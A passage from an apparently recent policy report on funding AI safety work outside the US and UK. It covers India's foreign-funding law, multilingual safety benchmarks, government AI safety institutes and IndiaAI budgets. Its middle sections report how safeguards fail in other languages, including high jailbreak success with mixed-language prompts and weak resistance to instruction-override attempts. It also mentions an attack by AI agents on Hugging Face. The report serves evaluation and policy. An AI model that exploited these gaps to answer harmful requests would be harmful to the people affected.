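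| Recipient in India | Grant or donation | Payment for work |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | Needs registration or prior permission to run a programme; a personal stipend probably does not | Allowed as salary or ordinary business fees |
| Non-profit or private university | Needs registration or prior permission | Allowed if it sells the service as ordinary business |
| State university | Exempt if the government wholly owns it and the national auditor must audit it | Allowed, subject to the university's own rules |
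| Ordinary company | Not on the usual list of eligible recipients | Allowed as ordinary business fees |

TaxGuru, an Indian tax website, lists the eligible recipients as individuals, families that Hindu law treats as a unit, associations and non-profit companies. An individual who wanted to run a fellowship like Cecil Abungu's would need permission, because it would be an educational programme.

A student with a research stipend is in a better position, though the law could be clearer. J.K. Shah Classes' *Foreign Contribution*, a set of course notes, lists salaries, trade payments and scholarships among the exceptions in section 4. Strictly, these are exceptions to a ban on foreign contributions to people such as judges and election candidates, which is separate from the duty to register. But that duty applies only to someone with a "programme", and it would be odd to let a judge but not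 a student accept a scholarship from abroad.

State universities may be the easiest route for a foreign donor. A 2020 government order exempts bodies that were created by a law or government order and meet the conditions in the table. The new forms include questions about each condition. The Indian Institutes of Technology appear to qualify, so a professor at IIT Madras could host a project on loss of control without following the instalment rules. IIIT Hyderabad, a public-private partnership, probably doesn't qualify. The donor has to accept the university's pace and priorities, and a student group has to find a professor who wants the project.

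Contracts are quicker than grants. A foreign institute could pay a Bangalore company to test a model in Hindi and Tamil, much as the British AI Security Institute paid the Cape Town group for four tasks. The company must deliver something worth the price; otherwise the payment still counts as a grant, whatever the document is called. The customer also chooses the research question, so a laboratory that relies on contracts may keep its staff employed for years without working on an idea of its own.

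### The pending Bill

A separate Amendment Bill, which the government introduced on 25 March 2026, applies when an organisation loses its registration, gives it up or fails to renew it. A government-appointed authority would take control of the organisation's foreign money and anything bought with it. If the organisation did not regain its registration in time, the authority could, without prior court approval, keep the assets permanently or sell them, according to ICNL's *India's FCRA Amendment Bill 2026* (2026). The Bill could also cover assets bought partly with Indian money.

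After protests, the lower house sent the Bill to a committee of 31 members from both houses on 12 August. Nair (2026), in *JPC likely to submit FCRA Bill report during Winter Session*, reported in mid-November that the committee had met four times since September and that the government might amend the Bill. As of 4 December it was still not law. Republic World (2026), in *Parliament's Winter Session From December 21 To 30*, expected the committee to report by the end of the session's first week, which would leave the government a few days to pass the Bill before the new year.

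The government says it wants to ensure that organisations use foreign money transparently and for its intended purpose. According to Business Standard's *Lok Sabha sends FCRA amendment Bill to 31-member JPC amid Oppn protests* (2026), the minister for parliamentary affairs, Kiren Rijiju, denied that the Bill targets any minority and told opponents, "There should be rules." The Bill is more lenient than the present law in one respect, as it would cut the maximum prison sentence for breaking the Act from five years to one, according to DNA's *FCRA Amendment Bill referred to JPC* (2026).

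Opposition parties and Christian groups fear that the state will take over schools and hospitals that churches built with foreign donations. Organisations linked to the Rashtriya Swayamsevak Sangh, a Hindu nationalist movement, asked the committee for a stronger Bill, but neither side is thinking of AI laboratories.

The Indian government has also defended its controls as a way to stop terrorists from raising money through charities, citing the standards of the Financial Action Task Force, the international body on money laundering and terrorist finance. The Task Force's 2024 assessment rated India only partially compliant on charities, ICNL reports, because the restrictions apply to every recipient of foreign money instead of only those at real risk of misuse. This assessment makes it hard to justify the same controls on a machine-learning laboratory, though a state may legitimately want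 to know who pays for political influence within its borders.

If the Bill passes, foreign donors will have less reason to pay for durable assets, and ICNL expects them to shift their funding from buildings to staff and short projects. An AI laboratory could reduce its risk by renting chips, since the authority can't seize what the laboratory doesn't own. But an anchor institution needs some lasting property, and it could lose everything it had bought with foreign grants if its registration lapsed.

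### How much the law explains

Some funders treat Indian applicants differently. *Additional Scrutiny for Indian Applicants*, an undated forum post by someone working on existential risk, quotes the application form of EA Funds, an effective altruism grantmaker, which warned applicants in India and China of "longer and more extensive reviews due to legal and administrative requirements". Applicants can't tell from this warning whether to expect a short delay or a refusal. The poster, who was applying, asked what the requirements were. Replies pointed to the FCRA, but nobody from EA Funds seems to have answered. One person added that a programme called Atlas had closed its India fund for similar reasons.

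China puts most of the burden on the foreign organisation. Under its law on overseas non-governmental organisations, in force since 2017, a foreign charity must either open a registered office or run a temporary activity of up to a year through a Chinese partner. If it does neither, Chinese groups and individuals may not accept its money. To open an office, it needs an official Chinese sponsor and police approval. Exchanges between universities or scientific institutes fall under other rules, so a university in California could work with one in Beijing more easily than a Berkeley charity could fund a student group there.

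South Africa has no equivalent of either system. A non-profit in Cape Town can accept a foreign grant without asking a ministry first, although its bank must follow the country's currency rules and an American foundation must still follow its own procedures. Even so, the Cape Town fellowship could not raise enough money to fill all its places.

India still receives substantial foreign funding despite its restrictions. American foundations gave more than $1.2 billion to India between 2020 and 2023, according to the Council on Foundations. ICNL puts foreign contributions from all countries at about $2.3 billion a year, across about 14,000 registered organisations. Open Philanthropy's air-quality programme has also lawfully spent large sums there. These figures mostly predate the 2026 Rules, which may reduce foreign funding.

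The FCRA is still a bigger obstacle for AI safety than the totals suggest. Established health charities registered long ago and employ people to file their returns, whereas most Indian AI safety groups are young, small and run by volunteers. A foundation with $2 million for AI safety in India could comply with the law by hiring a good lawyer and giving the money to two or three universities. If it wanted to give $20,000 each to 100 new groups, every group would need its own registration or permission, and many would probably break up before getting it.

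## Whether local research is useful elsewhere

Donors who want to reduce catastrophic risk have more reason to accept these legal obstacles if a laboratory in Bengaluru or Goiânia can produce results that other countries need. The Brazilian researcher who mapped safety work in Latin America thinks it can, and suggests that the region's most useful contribution may be work that requires native speakers of the languages in which models' safeguards fail.

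This work is part of multilingual safety, the study of how well a model's safeguards hold in languages other than English and in speech that mixes languages. A failure in one language can affect people who don't speak it. If a model refuses a dangerous request in English but answers it in Hausa, a criminal in Manchester can get the answer with translation software. However, the model may know less in Hausa, so its answer could be too poor to help him.

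### Why safeguards weaken outside English

Developers first train a language model on a huge amount of text and then train it to refuse harmful requests. English dominates both stages. Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) report in *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* that African languages make up less than 0.5% of the non-English documents in FineWeb2, a widely used collection of web text, while Russian alone makes up 13%. Safety training rarely takes place in languages other than English, and then only in a handful with plenty of text, according to *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI companies. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

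A model trained this way may learn to recognise a harmful request partly by its English wording. When the same request arrives in Yoruba, the model has to recognise it by its meaning, and its Yoruba may not be good enough for that.

Many people in India and Nigeria switch between English and another language within a sentence. In *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide*, a short summary of their own group's papers, Banerjee, Hazra and Mukherjee (2026) give a reason why the English words in such sentences may not help a safeguard. A model gives some words in a sentence more weight than others. In mixed sentences, the weight shifted away from words that signal danger, such as "violence", and towards harmless parts. A correction that detects and reverses this shift recovered about 80% of the lost safety. This supports the explanation, since a correction based on the wrong diagnosis would probably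 have done less.

Companies often add filters, separate from the model, that screen requests and answers. The Frontier Model Forum says it is still unclear whether failures in languages other than English come from the model, the filters or both. An outside researcher who tests a finished chatbot sees only the combined result. A laboratory in Nairobi could therefore show a company that its product fails in Swahili, but would often need the company's help to find out why.

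### How often safeguards fail

The largest gap in these studies is between English prompts and prompts that mix languages. In one study that Banerjee and colleagues summarise, attempts to get harmful answers succeeded about 9% of the time in English and about 69% of the time when the prompts were reworded in a mixture of languages. The rate passed 90% in some cases with Arabic and Hindi. Another of the group's studies used 3,150 harmful or borderline prompts across ten languages to test open models, including some from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi families. These models gave far more unsafe answers in languages with little training text, including Bengali, Swahili and Javanese.

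*TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a much smaller gap in a set of models that included more recent ones. The test has up to 986 prompts in each of seven African languages: Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Chichewa, Swahili, Yoruba and Xhosa. It records whether a model complied with a harmful request, refused it, or did neither, usually because it had misunderstood.

Across 16 models, the average rate of compliance with harmful requests was 15.8% in English and 17.2% in the African languages. The refusal rate changed more, falling from 78.1% in English to 62.7% in the African languages, because confused models gave off-target answers to 20.1% of requests, compared with 6.1% in English. Confusion was especially common in Amharic, which has its own script. Models split text into small units before processing it, and they do this less efficiently for Amharic than for languages in the Latin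 alphabet.

*Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) points out that when a model writes freely in a language it barely knows, a tester can mistake bad grammar for a safety failure. The study instead measures which of several fixed answers the model prefers. This avoids the problem but gives less evidence of what a user would see.

TukaBench also had different results for mixed speech. When Akinode and colleagues mixed English into the African prompts, the models understood more of them but on average complied with slightly fewer, perhaps because the English words triggered the safeguards. The study behind the 69% figure appeared in 2025 and used other languages, so the seriousness of this weakness may depend on the model and language.

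Some headline figures are even less informative. *IndicJR* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested 12 models with 45,216 prompts in 12 South Asian languages. In ordinary conversation, attempts to get round the safeguards succeeded almost every time. But these attempts wrapped a harmless task in suspicious instructions, and the researchers counted any answer without a refusal as a failure. When they made openly harmful requests, no more than 2% of most models' answers contained flagged material. The exception was Sarvam 1, an Indian model specialised in Indian languages, at 39%, which suggests that a locally built model can be good at Hindi but less safe in it than other models.

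MiJaBench, the Brazilian benchmark, mainly tests which groups a model protects. Brito, Rios and colleagues (2026) wrote it at the Federal University of Goiás and describe it in *Safety Is Not Universal*. Its 43,961 prompts, in English and Portuguese, are designed to make a model produce hate speech about one of 16 groups, such as Black people, immigrants or people with disabilities. They ran it on 14 models, including GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. A single model's rate of resisting these prompts varied by up to 42% depending on the target group.

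This pattern held in both languages, so MiJaBench is better evidence of unequal protection between groups than of weaker safeguards in Portuguese. Larger models were safer on average but had wider gaps between groups. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

### A joint test by governments

Government institutes have also tested models together. *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2025) announced an exercise led by Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom, and *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results. Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea also took part. Staff translated more than 6,000 prompts and tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages: English, Cantonese,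 Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Swahili, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu.

Safeguards were slightly weaker in other languages than in English, with a gap of up to about 10–15%. On average, one model gave acceptable answers 85.1% of the time and the other 73.7%. The models were worst at resisting attempts to trick them into ignoring their instructions. In Japanese, Korean and Swahili, at least one of the models responded acceptably to these attempts only about half the time. Japanese and Korean have far more text online than Swahili, so a shortage of training data can't be the whole explanation.

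English was not always the safest language. On privacy, the two models did about 8% and 14% worse in English than in their best other language. Canadian testers found that answers were acceptable only in Cantonese as often as they were acceptable only in English.

The results come from a single run, and few people checked the answers in most languages. The report also doesn't identify which model is which, so a government can't use it to choose between them. It is mainly useful for its lessons about method. A summary by Korea AISI, the South Korean institute, lists several: scoring is partly subjective, translations are imperfect and automated scoring has limits.

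### Whether the gap is closing

The best evidence of a trend comes from part of TukaBench. This part translates 100 harmful requests from an English benchmark into each African language, with native speakers correcting the machine translations. In an adapted version, native speakers gave the same requests an African setting. For instance, a request about cheating in online exams became one about particular school exams in Uganda. The table shows how often six models complied, with results for the seven African languages averaged.

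| Model | Original requests, English | Translated, African languages | Adapted requests, English | Adapted, African languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3% | 15% | 23% | 28% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1% | 3% | 7% | 11% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2% | 32% | 17% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1% | 8% | 8% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 4% | 11% | 8% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0% | 19% | 12% | 20% |

On the original requests, the gap between English and the African languages was 12 percentage points for GPT-4o but about two for GPT-5.2, and it was similarly small for Claude Opus 4.8. Each set has only 100 requests, so differences of a few points mean little. The language gap is nearly gone in the strongest models tested here for straightforward translated requests.

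DeepSeek 3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller and cheaper models, have not. A start-up in Lagos building a health chatbot on a tight budget may well choose a model like these. The people most likely to use African languages could therefore end up with the models that are least safe in them.

Better understanding of a language can also make a model more dangerous for a while. On Amharic requests from a separate set by Nigerian authors, Grok-3 complied or gave an off-target answer 63% of the time. The newer Grok-4.3 did so 46% of the time, but compliance alone rose from 13% to 18%, apparently because it understood and answered some harmful requests that had confused the older model. GPT-5.2 failed to refuse 43% of the Amharic requests, mostly because it misunderstood them, compared with 17% in English. If a later model understands Amharic well, researchers will have to check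 whether it refuses more of these requests or complies with more.

### Translating tests or hiring speakers

A developer in San Francisco might accept all of this and still see no need for a laboratory in Ibadan, because it could machine-translate its English tests or pay Yoruba speakers to write new ones.

Machine translation alone is a poor substitute for native speakers. In the joint exercise, software often confused Cantonese with Mandarin, so a native speaker had to correct the translations heavily. Akinode and colleagues avoided Google Translate for Yoruba because it did not reliably keep the accent marks. Banerjee and colleagues say that filters that translate a request before checking it often miss risks and sometimes misjudge harmless text.

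Even a perfect translation of a safety test can miss what matters in another country. Claude Opus 4.8 complied with 2% of the original American requests in TukaBench but 11% of the locally adapted ones. Both sets were in English, so translation does not explain the difference. A fluent Yoruba translator working from the American list would have missed these failures, which an English-speaking Nigerian could have found.

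The African setting may not explain all of the difference, because the adapted requests also contain more names and details than the originals. A fairer comparison would add the same amount of American detail to the original requests. The prompts by Nigerian authors can't show how much the setting matters, because Akinode and colleagues removed the ones GPT-5.2 easily refused, which left a harder set.

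The law can also change what counts as harm. One prompt in the joint exercise tested whether a model would help someone infringe the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Canadian testers pointed out that the copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so helping would have been harmless there. Harm can also depend on language, so Brito and colleagues took the hate speech for MiJaBench from separate English and Portuguese collections. An American racial insult that mentions watermelon, for example, doesn't carry that meaning in Portuguese. However, they used Qwen 3, a Chinese model, to write the finished prompts, so MiJaBench was only partly written by native speakers.

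Hiring speakers is a much better plan, and the studies show that it can work from a distance. TukaBench came from researchers at Microsoft and at universities in Montreal, who used writers in Nigeria and native speakers of each language. IndicJR's two researchers work for Oracle in the United States. Singapore's government brought together over 350 people from nine Asian countries, who got models to produce more than 1,000 stereotypes in regional languages. People who know Nigeria can also take that knowledge with them when they move abroad. David Adelani, who worked on both TukaBench and the readiness report, belongs to a Montreal university as well as Masakhane, a network of researchers on African languages.

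It's also hard to replace native speakers with software that marks the answers. Akinode and colleagues had three native speakers label each of 1,500 answers and compared their majority verdicts with GPT-4.1's. The model agreed with them 80% of the time in Swahili but only 57% in Amharic. Across all the languages, Claude Opus 5 agreed with them 68% of the time, only slightly more than GPT-4.1's 65%. This makes the compliance rates in the table uncertain, since GPT-4.1 produced them. It also means developers will need people who know these languages for some time, although they could be contractors.

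The case for a local institution therefore depends less on language skills than on who chooses the tests and publishes the results. A company has more commercial reason to test in Hindi, which has hundreds of millions of speakers, than in Chichewa. AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons that was also used in the joint exercise, covers English, French and Chinese. According to the Frontier Model Forum, MLCommons plans to add Hindi, Tamil, Malay, Korean and Japanese, but no African languages. A university in Goiás can also publish embarrassing results that a company could keep to itself.

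A permanent group could also repeat its tests. Banerjee and colleagues warn that safety fixes made in English may not carry over to other languages, so each new version of a model needs to be checked again. Tests also become less useful once they leak into training data, and the Forum recommends replacing them regularly and keeping some private. A company could do this work with long-term contractors, but an independent group could continue if the company lost interest.

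Such groups would have to choose their languages carefully. Azime and colleagues grade African languages by available text and benchmarks, current model performance, national AI policy and number of speakers. They put only 58 of Africa's more than 2,000 languages above the lowest category, which they call "foundational support needed". For most of the others, a safety test would mainly show that models don't understand the language. Segun and colleagues propose tests in at least 25 African languages, but 25 would still leave out more than half of the 58.

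### Other candidates for local work

Outsiders would find some kinds of local research much more useful than others. The table compares six, starting with the everyday multilingual tests described above.

| Research | Who would use it | What it needs | Risk it mainly addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual tests of ordinary misuse | Developers, regulators | Native speakers and a modest computing budget | Everyday harm |
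| Tests of models in public services | Ministries and their suppliers | Access to the system in use, and experts in law or medicine | Everyday harm |
| Records of local incidents | Regulators, test designers | Permanent staff, and contacts in courts, banks and the press | Everyday harm, with some warning of larger failures |
| Harm taxonomies for India | Test designers, social researchers | Long fieldwork and the trust of participants | Everyday harm |
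| Biological and cyber defence | Developers, security agencies, hospitals | Specialists fluent in the language, secure facilities and legal clearance | Catastrophic risk |
| Alignment research on open models | Developers, other researchers | Machine-learning researchers, supervision and computing | Catastrophic risk |

Public services are an obvious subject for a local laboratory because the rules differ in every country. CeRAI, for example, has tested models on Indian law. A local laboratory could also check whether corrections made in one language carry over to others. In a study of eight languages, Banerjee and colleagues corrected facts inside models in English and found that the corrections often did not carry over to Hindi, Tamil and Kannada. If a developer fixed an error about who qualifies for a pension, a Tamil speaker might still get the old answer.

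If the Indian team published a procedure for checking every correction in every language a service supports, that procedure could be useful in Kenya, even though a list of errors about Indian pensions would not be.

Incident records have a similar limit. In *Developing AI Safety Benchmarks and Databases in the Indian Context*, Basotia and Kashyap J describe a student project that collected AI risks in Indian education and lending from research, policy papers and news reports. They recorded whom each risk affects, its cause and the kind of harm, and also built a test for bias in education. Foreign readers would learn most from the causes. A bank in Nairobi would gain little from knowing that a lender in Pune wrongly refused loans, but it could check its own system if the record explained that the software had misread a common type of surname. A database also needs someone to update it for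 years, which is hard for a student project because its members graduate.

A harm taxonomy, an organised list of the ways a system can hurt people, comes before tests or records. A London-based team proposed spending six months with informal workers, farm labourers and slum residents in India, and asking more than 100 of them how AI affects their lives. The plan includes turning the answers into tests, for instance of software that decides who gets welfare payments. Developers would have trouble using the list without those tests. The fieldwork has to happen in India, but evidently a team based elsewhere can lead it.

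None of this offers much to a donor who cares only about catastrophic risk. Biological and cyber defence is more promising, because it addresses that risk and can also require local knowledge. The Frontier Model Forum says public tests in these areas are especially concentrated in English, while multilingual tests mostly cover subjects such as hate speech and child safety. It wants tests to measure uplift, which is how much more someone can do with a model than without it. Measuring this requires knowing what that person could already find with a web search in Hindi or Swahili. Advice on obtaining a biological material is also more dangerous in a country that barely controls access to it.

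A new group would find these tests hard to build. Each language needs people who know both the language and the science, and the Forum says such people are scarce. A test about weapons can contain dangerous information, so translators and computer systems need vetting. American export controls may prevent a company from sharing its test questions with a laboratory abroad. The Forum suggests that government institutes bring the experts together and provide secure facilities, which would leave little room for volunteers.

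A smaller group could work on defences that don't involve testing models for weapons knowledge. The Brazilian mapmaker worries that Latin America's poorly protected public health and biology databases could help someone cause an epidemic. Securing the records of a hospital in Recife takes ordinary computer security and the hospital's cooperation. Other countries would benefit because an epidemic can cross borders. However, a security firm might do the work just as well as an AI safety laboratory.

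Alignment research that needs no local knowledge is useful everywhere. If the Buenos Aires group finds a better way to monitor a model's reasoning, a company in London can use it without knowing anything about Argentina. For the same reason, the group gains no special advantage from being in Argentina, so it has to compete with researchers in Berkeley on quality and cost. It may also have to compete with cheap AI agents like those Chen and colleagues tested.

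Some local work is also useful for alignment research. Brito and colleagues found that models protect some groups better than others, so they trained a small model, with about a billion parameters, to refuse hate speech about certain groups. It also became much better at refusing hate speech about groups not included in the training. Developers everywhere need to know when safety training carries over to unfamiliar situations, because they can't train a model on every dangerous request it might receive. A team in Goiás could study this further by training a model to refuse such requests in Portuguese and testing it in Guarani, which would require knowledge of the languages and skill in machine learning.

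## What governments in other countries fund and control

A laboratory in Goiás or Bengaluru has to pay salaries for many years, and in most countries the state already funds much academic research. Government money also avoids some of the difficulties of foreign grants. India's foreign funding law, the FCRA, doesn't restrict what an Indian ministry gives to an Indian group, and an official in Brasília is more likely than an evaluator in San Francisco to know which Brazilian universities do good work. But ministers answer to voters, who may worry more about jobs and fraud than about losing control of AI. Public money could build permanent institutions that do little about catastrophic risk.

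### Institutes outside the two centres

The table compares the AI safety institutes that other governments have set up. It also includes the European Union's AI Office, which does similar work but is also a regulator. A dash means there is no clear public information.

| Government | Start | Budget | Power to test companies' models | Published work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | November 2024 | CA$50 million over five years | With the company's consent | Joint tests with other institutes |
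| Japan | February 2024 | – | With the company's consent | Guides to evaluating and attacking models; joint tests |
| South Korea | November 2024 | – | With the company's consent | Joint tests and a summary of their lessons |
| Singapore | May 2024 | S$50 million for the university centre that hosts it | With the company's consent | Joint tests, which it helped to lead |
| India | Announced January 2025 | Part of a ₹20.46 crore safety budget | None so far | Outside projects; no known tests of leading models |
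| France | January 2025 | Relies on existing agencies | With the company's consent | Joint tests |
| European Union | May 2024 | Part of the European Commission | Legal power since August 2026 | Code of practice for developers; joint tests |
| Australia | Announced November 2025 | About A$30 million | With the company's consent | Joint tests, before the institute opened |
| Kenya | – | – | – | Joint tests |

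Staff numbers would be hard to compare because some of these bodies are largely networks. The French institute coordinates existing agencies and laboratories, and the Indian one plans to work through researchers at partner universities.

None of the known budgets is large by the standards of the field's main donor, Coefficient Giving. The Canadian institute's budget is about US$7 million a year, based on the figure in Wikipedia's *Artificial intelligence safety institute*. Coefficient Giving's latest grant to Redwood Research is worth about five times as much per year. The Canadian institute is inside a ministry and has a partnership with a national research organisation, so it is less vulnerable than BAISH to one donor changing its mind, though a new government could still close it.

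The EU's office is the only body in the table that can compel a developer to cooperate. It can demand documents and evaluate general-purpose models, and the Commission can fine companies that break the EU's AI Act. The other institutes depend on models that anyone can download or that a company agrees to share. For example, the government institutes ran their joint multilingual tests on two open models, which they could use without anyone's permission.

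Ten of these bodies, including the American and British ones, belong to an international network. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the members in July 2026 as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) lists the same ten before the first meeting in November 2024, so the network has not grown in nearly two years. India is not a member, and Kenya is the only low- or middle-income country in the network.

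The International Network of AI Safety Institutes is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain coordinates it, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The network's original mission statement put joint research on the risks of advanced AI first among four priorities. The members now concentrate on how to measure what AI systems do, and they completed their first guide to best practice in July 2026. Better measurement would help anyone who tests for dangerous capabilities, but the focus on measurement doesn't oblige members to run such tests.

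### India's institute

India's institute is still mostly a plan. The government consulted companies, academics and charities about it in 2024, according to a reply in the upper house of parliament (Rajya Sabha, 2024). IndiaAI, the agency that runs the national AI programme, announced a "hub and spoke" model in *India Takes the Lead* (2025), in which universities and companies would join a central hub and take on projects.

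When IndiaAI called for partners in May 2025, it said that each partner would set up its own "cell" and that the hub would decide what each cell worked on. Universities, companies, trusts and government bodies could apply if they had AI expertise and the necessary infrastructure. A volunteer group like AI Safety India would struggle to meet these conditions.

This design could create anchor institutions cheaply. A cell at IIT Madras could use professors and buildings that the state already pays for and that would remain after a project ended. But a professor who wanted to study deception in language models would have to persuade the hub to assign that subject. Three of the official mandate's four parts cover Indian tools for reducing AI risks, guidance for AI governance, and training. Only the fourth, preparing India for "next-generation AI systems", points clearly towards catastrophic risk,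 though that phrase could also cover many other things.

It is unclear whether the institute exists. In March 2026 the government magazine New India Samachar (2026) described it as already at work. Two months later the government was advertising for a director on contract, whose duties included settling the institute's scope of work (IndiaAI, *Director*, 2026). In September it advertised for a manager, also on contract, to help with the institute's "establishment and build-out" (IndiaAI, *General Manager*, 2026). In late November, NDTV's *AI Liability Framework, Safety Institute* reported that the government was still considering an institute, while Mint's *AI governance* (2026) referred to efforts to make it operational.

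India's government probably has a safety programme with the institute's name but not yet a body that can test models. Sudeep Shrivastava, the IndiaAI Mission's chief operating officer, said in October that the mission had 13 safety projects and would add more after the institute's "formal constitution", according to *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (Ayush, 2026). The earlier projects cover topics such as bias, privacy, explaining a model's decisions, and machine unlearning, which removes particular knowledge from a trained model. The five projects from the December 2024 call add work on testing models' resilience and on bias audits, according to the Press Information Bureau. Most of this work concerns everyday harm, though unlearning could matter for catastrophic risk if researchers used it to remove knowledge about weapons.

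A developer releasing a model in India has no official Indian safety test to run. Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, complained at the same event that India had not produced "a single AI safety benchmark". That is too strong if student work counts, since Basotia and Kashyap J built a test for bias in education.

In *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute*, published in Hindustan Times, Rudra Chaudhuri notes that no Indian body exists solely to assess independently the models released to Indian users. He argues that the armed forces also need tests they can trust before they use AI in decisions about force, and that they shouldn't rely on the company that sold them the system for those tests. He compares the institute to the Indian Space Research Organisation, founded in 1969, and wants a scientist of similar standing to lead it. India's space programme shows that a state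 can build expertise that private donors would not have paid for, but it took decades and a great deal of money.

### What the IndiaAI Mission has spent

The IndiaAI Mission funds the institute. The government approved the Mission in March 2024 with a budget of ₹10,371.92 crore (about $1.2 billion) over five years. Financial Express reports that 44% of the budget goes to computing, 19% to building Indian models, 19% to finance for start-ups and ₹20.46 crore (about $2.4 million) to safe and trusted AI. That last amount is a fifth of the sum set aside for overheads and contingencies.

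Even this amount is about three times the total of the seven foundation grants in the earlier table for work outside the United States and Britain, but only about a fifteenth of the Canadian institute's budget over the same length of time. If the government spent all of it on the 13 projects, each would get roughly $180,000, and nothing would be left for its own institute.

India has so far released very little of the money it planned to spend. *India's AI Ecosystem* (Roy and Kushe, 2026) takes the funding figures from the government's written reply to parliament.

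| Financial year | Revised budget | Released |
|---|---|---|
| 2024–25 | ₹173 crore | ₹21.79 crore |
| 2025–26 | ₹800 crore | ₹379.15 crore |
| Both years | ₹973 crore | ₹400.94 crore |

The two releases come to 3.9% of the five-year outlay. The government first budgeted ₹2,000 crore for 2025–26, then cut that amount, and it allocated ₹1,000 crore for 2026–27. These figures cover the whole Mission, so they don't show how much of the safety money has reached researchers.

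Roy and Kushe blame the shortfall on a lack of priorities, because the Mission is trying to develop every part of the AI industry at once. The way the government pays for computing may explain more of it. Private companies buy the chips, and the Mission subsidises the hours that researchers and start-ups use. By the end of July 2026 it had approved 9.3 million chip-hours. Business Standard's *Govt to release draft AI regulation paper within 30 days* (2026) puts the suppliers' average price at nearly ₹115 an hour, of which users pay about ₹65. At those rates the subsidy on all 9.3 million hours would be about ₹47 crore, only 1% of the computing budget.

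The Mission had secured access to over 45,000 chips by June 2026 without spending much, but Financial Express quotes a recent report that nearly 80% were unused. If the government reserved 1% of the chips, about 450, for safety researchers for a year, the computing would be worth about ₹45 crore at the suppliers' price, more than twice the whole five-year safety budget. Researchers would still need salaries, and few Indian safety groups could use that many chips today. But a ministry that finds it hard to spend its computing budget could make such an offer more easily than a foundation could.

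The Mission may also have helped bring people back to India. One of the first four teams it chose to build Indian models launched a speech and text model, Chariot-1, in November 2026. According to Asianet Newsable's *MeitY Secretary Confirms Government AI Regulation Papers Coming Soon*, its creators are two Indians who studied at Stanford and worked in leading AI laboratories before returning. They might have returned anyway, and two people are too few to show a trend. Still, they had a well-supplied project to return to, which Indians on safety teams in London don't yet have. The Mission has also awarded 686 fellowships for AI education and research at 178 institutions. If it reserved one in twenty for safety research, India would have 34 funded safety fellows, more than Axiom Futures, AI Safety India and the other small groups are likely to support soon.

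### The February summit and the missing consultation paper

India hosted the fourth in a series of international AI summits in New Delhi in February 2026. Britain held the first at Bletchley Park in 2023 to discuss catastrophic risks, including loss of control. Safety was one of many subjects at the 2026 summit. Transformer's *India’s AI summit is trying to do too much* (2026) reported before the event that it had seven working groups, on subjects including skills, development and access to computing. Abhishek Singh, who ran the IndiaAI Mission, said that risks were still on the agenda but "the conversations have moved on from Bletchley Park".

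More than 90 countries signed the summit's declaration, according to Roy and Kushe, and investment pledges passed $200 billion. Thirteen companies also made voluntary commitments to share aggregate data about how people use AI and to test models in more languages. Both are useful to a government that wants to plan retraining or buy a chatbot that works in Tamil, but neither commitment requires a company to look for signs that its model might escape control. The working group on safety planned a shared collection of testing tools, which could help small laboratories. At the summit, organisations from South Africa, India and Brazil planned to launch a research network on AI safety for the Global South.

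The Indian government's view of catastrophic risk changed more after the summit than during it. The government had previously argued that existing laws were enough, but in October Shrivastava called for proper guardrails. He cited the attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face and Anthropic's release of Mythos, a model the company had restricted because of its capabilities. S. Krishnan, the most senior official in the electronics and IT ministry, said that existential risks were now "laid out far more explicitly", according to Hindustan Times' *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month*. Events at two American companies seem to have influenced Indian officials more than any local research did, though a working institute could have advised them on what those events meant for India.

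On 8 October the minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised a consultation paper on AI regulation within a month. Two weeks later he said that AI's risks now justified a law and that the paper would appear in the coming weeks, as EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026) reported. On 24 November officials told NDTV that the paper was still going through internal checks and would then go to other ministries before the public saw it. The next day Krishnan said it was in its final stages.

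It is also unclear what India will require. NDTV Profit's *AI Models May Need To Pass Tests Before Launch* cites unnamed sources who said the government was weighing separate safety requirements for the most powerful models. They expected a 60-day consultation and possibly a law in the next budget session. Officials quoted by NDTV described a more modest plan that would rely on existing laws where possible and add rules on liability and testing standards. If India adopts the stricter version, it will need people who can run the tests, and the institute will matter much more than one would expect from its budget.

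Sector regulators have moved faster. In June the Reserve Bank of India published draft guidelines on the risks of using models in banking, and in October the telecoms regulator proposed incident reporting and human oversight. Both proposals concern everyday failures in banks and networks. But regulators have permanent staff and powers over the companies they supervise, unlike the student projects that try to record AI incidents.

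### Brazil and China

Brazil has no AI safety institute, though two think tanks have proposed a design for one. It has potential staff, such as the team in Goiás that created MiJaBench, and public universities that could host them. An institute organised like India's could fund posts at those universities without waiting for a new building in Brasília. Brazil's 2024 national AI plan envisaged R$23 billion of investment over four years. If 0.2% of that went to an institute, the share India gives to safety, it would receive roughly $8 million. That is about eight times what Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures gave to Condor Camp and the Argentine scholarships combined.

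Such an institute would also create jobs that the region's volunteers could apply for. It would probably start with local priorities, since Brazilian politicians have more reason to fund tests for fraud in Portuguese than research on loss of control over AI. Whether it did both would depend on its mandate, which the think tanks can only recommend.

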